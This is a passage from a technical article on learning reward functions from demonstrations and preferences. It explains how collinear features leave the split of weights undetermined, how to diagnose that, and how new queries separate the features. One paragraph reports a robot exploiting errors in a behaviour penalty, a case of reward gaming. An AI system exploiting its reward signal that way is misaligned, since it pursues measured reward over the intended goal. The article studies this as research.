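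Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training. They repeatedly added trajectories from the robot's latest behaviour, which should reveal where the learned reward is wrong, but performance remained poor. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and better ways of choosing new comparisons might still help.

Both studies used weight decay, which shrinks the reward network's weights much as an L2 penalty does, but neither tested whether a stronger or weaker penalty would help. Tien and colleagues chose the strength of the decay by accuracy on held-out comparisons, but these resembled the training data, so a reward based on the wrong feature could score as well as one based on the right one. Chen and colleagues used the same weight decay for every method.

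Tien and colleagues tested a penalty on the robot's behaviour, subtracting reward when its states and actions differed from those in the training data, as measured by a separate network. The robot exploited errors in this penalty too, and performance got worse. This is evidence against one way of keeping behaviour close to the data, but it has little bearing on how L1 and L2 penalties divide credit among features.

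### Refitting with only the prior changed

None of these studies isolates the effect of a prior on how credit is divided. That would require fitting the same behaviour several times, changing only the prior, and comparing the weights of features with a known correlation. Losey and colleagues come close, but their participants reacted to the robot's changing path, so the two rules learned from different pushes. Choi and Kim changed the prior in their grid experiment, but they reported the total error across all the weights. The two-sensor experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had exactly collinear features, but it compared planning methods rather than priors.

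Two more recent studies compare learned weights with true ones, but neither settles the question. Katupilla and Lakshminath report an error of 1.355 for their Bayesian sampler and 1.194 for a maximum-entropy fit. They caution that the two errors measure different things, because the sampler learns a separate reward for each of two kinds of expert, while the maximum-entropy method fits a single reward to both. They compare that single reward with the nearer of the two true rewards. Even a fair comparison would not have separated the effect of the prior from the effect of sorting the experts.

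The other study, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, recovers both the features and their changing weights. The same reward can be split into features and weights in infinitely many ways, so the researchers have to convert the recovered weights to another set of features and standardize them before comparing them with the true weights. A designer who does not know the true reward cannot make that comparison.

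Refitting a reward to resampled demonstrations under a fixed prior would also show how much the weights depend on a few trajectories, but none of these studies does this. None of them fits a linear reward over named features, such as an answer's length and politeness, to people's judgments of a language model.

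## When individual weights mislead, and how to check them

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a site with grass but no flower bed, where the shortcut crosses one unit of grass and is otherwise equal to the paved route. Evenly split weights, (−1, −1), predict that the demonstrator would avoid this shortcut 73% of the time. The corner solutions, (−2, 0) and (0, −2), predict 88% and 50%. All three pairs predict 88% in the original garden, so a designer couldn't detect the difference from the robot's performance there.

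### Which predictions depend on the split

Write the weights again as −1 + t for grass and −1 − t for the flower bed. If one option has g more units of grass and b more units of flower bed than another, the difference in reward between them is

−(g + b) + t(g − b).

The split, t, drops out exactly when g equals b. Predictions about a shortcut twice as long, with two units of each feature, are therefore safe, although the demonstrator never faced one.

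| Weights (grass, flower bed) | Avoids the original shortcut | Avoids grass without flowers | Prefers grass without flowers to flowers without grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| −2, 0 | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| 0, −2 | 88% | 50% | 88% |

Every split gives the same prediction for a new choice if the difference in feature counts between its options is a linear combination of differences the demonstrator faced. For example, the hillside robot will plan the same routes to any new house however the weight is divided between climbing and descending. But if it has to choose between a house 10 metres above the depot and one 10 metres below, moving one unit of weight from descending to climbing changes the difference in reward between them by 20.

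*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) tested this kind of transfer with neural networks. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task's training data the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often a standard reward model, trained separately on each task, scored the correct trajectory higher.

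| Task | Numerical inputs, before the swap | Numerical inputs, after | Camera images, before the swap | Camera images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

Size and colour were perfectly tied in every task, yet accuracy after the swap ranged from 5% to 99%. The comparisons could not determine how credit was split between size and colour, so the split must have come from the inputs, the network and its training. Accuracy before the swap was a poor predictor of the split. Tran and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on held-out trajectories as evidence only about prediction in the same setting. They require tests in a different setting for claims about transfer, and interventions or data with known true parameters for claims about recovering the reward.

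Moving an object can also help separate collinear features. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that learns while a vase stands on a laptop. When the laptop moves, it is unclear whether the robot should keep away from the laptop or the vase. Their method uses a person's corrections near the laptop to work out which learned feature depends on it. They warn against simply adding a new feature whenever the old ones fail, because more features can create more misleading correlations.

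### Misreadings of single weights

A zero weight is easy to mistake for indifference. As earlier examples showed, an L1 penalty can set a weight to zero because another feature already has the credit. A person's limited attention can have a similar effect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The arm passes a laptop at varying distances, so the fit infers that the laptop hardly matters. They model the probability of a trajectory as

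P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢfᵢ(τ)),

where βᵢ is the attention the person pays to feature i. The demonstrations determine only the product βᵢθᵢ, and if βᵢ is zero, any reward weight fits. This ambiguity can affect a feature that is not collinear with anything.

Deleting small weights in bulk is risky. In the earlier example, ten copies of a feature each had a weight of −0.19. A designer who removes every weight with magnitude below 0.25 would delete all ten, and the predicted chance of the shortcut would rise from 13% to 50%.

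When features have different units, the one with the larger weight can also contribute less to the difference in reward between options. Suppose a fit gives weights of −0.5 per minute of travel and −0.01 per metre, and speeds vary enough to estimate both. If two routes differ by one minute and 200 metres, time contributes 0.5 to the difference in reward and distance contributes 2. If two other routes differ by five minutes and 50 metres, time contributes 2.5 and distance 0.5. Ranking features by contribution therefore depends on how much the available options differ in each one.

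When two features are collinear, the effect of editing one of them depends on the arbitrary split of credit between them. The table shows the chance of taking the shortcut in the original garden.

| Edit | Starting from (−1, −1) | Starting from (−2, 0) | Starting from (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Delete the flower-bed feature | 27% | 12% | 50% |
| Double the grass weight | 5% | 2% | 12% |
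| Delete the flower-bed feature and refit | 12% | 12% | 12% |

A designer who deletes the flower-bed feature without refitting could conclude that the flower bed is irrelevant, fairly important or the only thing that matters, depending on how the prior or regularizer split the weight. Refitting after the deletion removes this dependence but is no better as a test of importance. The grass feature then gets the full −2 and the fit is as good as before, as it would be if the designer had deleted grass instead.

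### An even split or a single cause

The trips can't determine the split, so which one to report depends on the consequences of being wrong. If neither weight is positive, t lies between −1 and 1. The even split, at t = 0, is wrong by at most 1, while either corner can be wrong by 2. Lazzati and Metelli prove the corresponding result for estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. The midpoint of the range the evidence allows has the smallest worst-case error. In their simulated example, six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, could be wrong by at most 0.82, and its actual error was 0.19. An arbitrary compatible reward could have been wrong by 1.64.

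The even split also limits how much the robot can lose from a bad decision. Suppose the shortcut at the site without flowers saves time worth s, where s is between 0 and 2. If the robot takes the shortcut and the true grass weight is −2, it loses 2 − s compared with the paved route. If it refuses and the true grass weight is 0, it loses s. A robot with the even split takes the shortcut when s is above 1, so it always risks the smaller of the two possible losses. A robot that puts all the weight on grass refuses even when s is 1.9, and could lose 1.9.

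These guarantees depend on the allowed range of weights. If the designer knows that the flower-bed weight is between −0.5 and 0, the midpoint is −0.25 for the flower bed and −1.75 for grass. The guarantees also apply only to reward, not to probability. At the site without flowers, the predictions range from 50% to 88%, so the probability with the smallest worst-case error is 69%, slightly below the 73% that the even split gives.

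The average error depends on how likely each explanation is. Suppose only one feature truly matters, and let p be the probability that it is grass.

| Estimate | Mean squared error in t | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All weight on grass | 4(1 − p) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Weight divided in proportion to the probabilities | 4p(1 − p) | 1 | 0.36 |

Putting all the weight on the more probable feature is better than splitting it evenly once p exceeds 75%. Dividing the weight in proportion to the probabilities is never worse than either option, and at p = 0.9 it gives −1.8 to grass and −0.2 to the flower bed.

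A sparse answer can help when a decision depends on knowing which feature matters. If only one does, an even split never identifies it, while a designer who picks the likelier feature is right with probability p. For example, someone deciding whether to fit mudguards or move a flower bed needs to know which problem bothers the demonstrator. Domain knowledge may help here. If customers have complained about muddy parcels and nobody has mentioned the flowers, a prior that favours grass is reasonable, but an L1 solver's choice between exact copies isn't based on any such evidence.

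### Checks on an existing fit

The first step is to compute the covariance of the features over all available trajectories, including those the demonstrator never took. Each recorded trip has its own covariance matrix, computed from the feature counts of the available options, weighted by their probabilities under the fitted model. After adding these matrices and putting the features on comparable scales, one can find the eigenvectors, the directions in which the matrix only stretches a vector. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero are the flat directions. For the robot's 100 trips, the eigenvalue is about 21 along the sum of the weights and exactly 0 along their difference.

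A table of pairwise correlations can miss collinearity. Suppose the miles on each of four road types vary independently and by equal amounts, and a fifth feature is the total length. No two features have a correlation above 0.5, but the five are exactly collinear, so their covariance matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Checking the covariance still depends on a correct list of options, and it cannot show which feature the person cares about. When outcomes are random, the check must also exclude the variation due to chance.

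Merker and colleagues instead use the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. A person who controls a feature carefully should keep it fairly constant, so the researchers compare its variance with the variance produced by simulated demonstrators who either care about the feature or ignore it. This can detect poor attention but not collinearity. Grass and flower beds have identical counts on every trip, so their variances are also identical and the check cannot separate them. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the variances as independent although features are often correlated.

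Once we know the flat directions, we can add up the contributions of the features in each collinear group. In the original garden, grass and the flower bed together contribute about −2 to the shortcut, with a standard error of 0.3, however the credit is split between them. This total shows how much the group matters for a particular choice, but not which member matters. The sum has to use the actual differences in counts, because adding weights in different units would be meaningless.

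A common check is to resample the demonstrations and refit, but this can be falsely reassuring when features are exact copies, because the method determines how the weight is split. Under the Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, every resample of the robot's trips gives grass and flower beds equal weights. Across resamples, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.14, far below its posterior standard deviation of 0.72. Under an L1 penalty, a solver that always updates grass first gives flower beds zero weight in every resample, which looks like perfect agreement. Resampling is more useful for near copies, where a few trips can change which feature gets the weight.

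The designer should therefore also change the prior's shape and relative widths, the starting weights and the order of the features. If the combined contribution stays the same while the separate weights change, the data do not determine the split. If a few refits agree, the split may still be undetermined, because the refits may share an assumption. A more thorough check is to find the lowest and highest values each weight can take while the model fits almost as well as it does at its best. If each of the robot's weights must lie between −5 and 5 and the log-likelihood may fall by up to 2, the flower-bed weight can be anything from −5 to about 3.6, while the combined weight stays between −2.7 and −1.4.

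A joint posterior adds probabilities to these ranges. The interval for a quantity of interest comes from first calculating that quantity for each sampled pair of weights. Under the Gaussian prior, the chance that the demonstrator avoids grass at the new site has a 95% interval from about 40% to 92%. Comparing the posterior with the prior also helps. The standard deviation of the combined weight falls from 1.41 to about 0.3 after the trips, while that of t stays at 0.71. An unchanged standard deviation is a clear sign that the data contributed nothing along that direction. The interval's reliability still depends on the prior, the likelihood and the sampler.

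### New choices that separate the features

None of these checks can replace choices in which one feature changes without the other. The table compares three choices, starting from the even split and the Gaussian prior and assuming the combined weight is known.

| Choice | Curvature along t per choice | Standard deviation of t after 10 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original shortcut or paved route | 0 | 0.71 |
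| Grass without flowers or paved route | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Grass without flowers or flowers without grass | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The last choice is about five times as informative as the second because it makes the person choose between the two features. If only one feature matters, and it is equally likely to be grass or flowers, each such choice changes the odds by a factor of 7.4, so two consistent choices give odds of about 55 to 1. These odds hold only if the new options don't differ in other ways, such as noise or traffic, and the person's preferences are the same in both places.

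People can also be told which feature needs attention. In Merker and colleagues' study, 12 people guided a real robot arm to add to a set of demonstrations that taught one feature poorly. When an explanation named that feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a normalized scale. The reward became slightly worse when people received no guidance (−0.018) or first watched the robot's current behaviour (−0.016). Part of the gain came from the fitting method, which gave the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations only when people had received the explanation. When the researchers used that weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

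### Asking people about features

A designer can also ask for the reason behind a choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two trajectories and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. They assume that people answer according to contributions:

P(person names feature i) ∝ exp(β|θᵢ| · |difference in feature i|).

Their main formula omits the absolute value around θᵢ, which would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. But the formula they use to estimate β includes the absolute value.

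This kind of question can separate exact copies without requiring a new garden. With β = 1, a person would give grass as the reason for avoiding the original shortcut 88% of the time if their weights were (−2, 0), 50% if they were (−1, −1), and 12% if they were (0, −2). The answers are only as reliable as people's knowledge of their own reasons, and people have to be able to understand the features.

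Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving style, with seven features and ten participants. Each participant answered 20 questions with the extra feature question and 20 without it. In new traffic scenes, participants chose the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. The answers to the feature questions may not account for the whole improvement. In a pilot study, people's comparisons were also much more consistent when they answered feature questions, perhaps because the method chose pairs of trajectories that differed in only a few features.

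Participants could also answer "I don't know". In simulations, this option improved learning, but performance fell when the program took it into account in choosing questions. Basu and colleagues assume that people give this answer when the features contribute about equally, yet they discard it when updating the weights, even though it would give the robot some evidence for an even split.

Reasons can also be used to generate new comparisons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features mattered and treat any feature they do not mention as irrelevant. They then swap the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keep the person's preference. If the demonstrator prefers the paved route "because of the grass", the swap moves the flower bed to the paved route. In this invented choice, the demonstrator prefers flowers without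 grass to grass without flowers, a comparison that the garden could not provide. In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons. But someone who mentions only the main reason may still care about the flowers. If that person cites the grass on every trip, every invented choice favors flowers over grass, which exaggerates the difference between the weights.

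Hwang and colleagues attached a reason, "the cube is larger", to each comparison. Their method splits the network's representation of a trajectory into a part aligned with the reason and a remainder, and trains the aligned part to explain the preference. On the Pick task, accuracy after the colour swap was 82%, versus 60% for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. A simpler method that used the same reasons reached only 62%, so the way the model used them mattered. A program wrote the reasons, and people's explanations may be less reliable.

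Questions about the weights themselves need more care, because the answer can depend on an assumption built into the question. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a feature query leaves some weights free and fixes the others. If the designer judges the answer by behaviour in the original garden, the best grass weight is −2 when the flower-bed weight is fixed at 0, and 0 when it is fixed at −2. The designer should instead judge the answer in an environment where the features occur separately.

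*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) lets the robot choose its own comparisons. The method keeps the Gaussian estimate for features that the demonstrations taught well, uses a flat prior for poorly taught ones and pulls apparently irrelevant weights toward zero. The robot then asks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations, the average reward after five questions was 13% higher than with the standard method. In a study with 12 people, both the new prior and an explanation naming the uncertain feature significantly improved the learned reward. The researchers told the robot which feature was poorly taught, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself.

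This prior would need to change for collinear features because it removes any correlation between well-taught and poorly taught weights. The demonstrations established only that the grass and flower bed weights add up to about −2, and the robot would lose this information if it classified grass as well taught and the flower bed as poorly taught. Keeping the full covariance matrix would preserve the information while still directing the robot's questions at how that total is split between the two weights.

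Focusing on one feature for too long also hurt performance in the simulations. When one feature was poorly taught and people were told in the explanations to consider only that feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others, and because the method limits the norm of the weights, the other weights shrank as that feature's weight grew. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the questions as the uncertainty falls, but have not tested when to do so.
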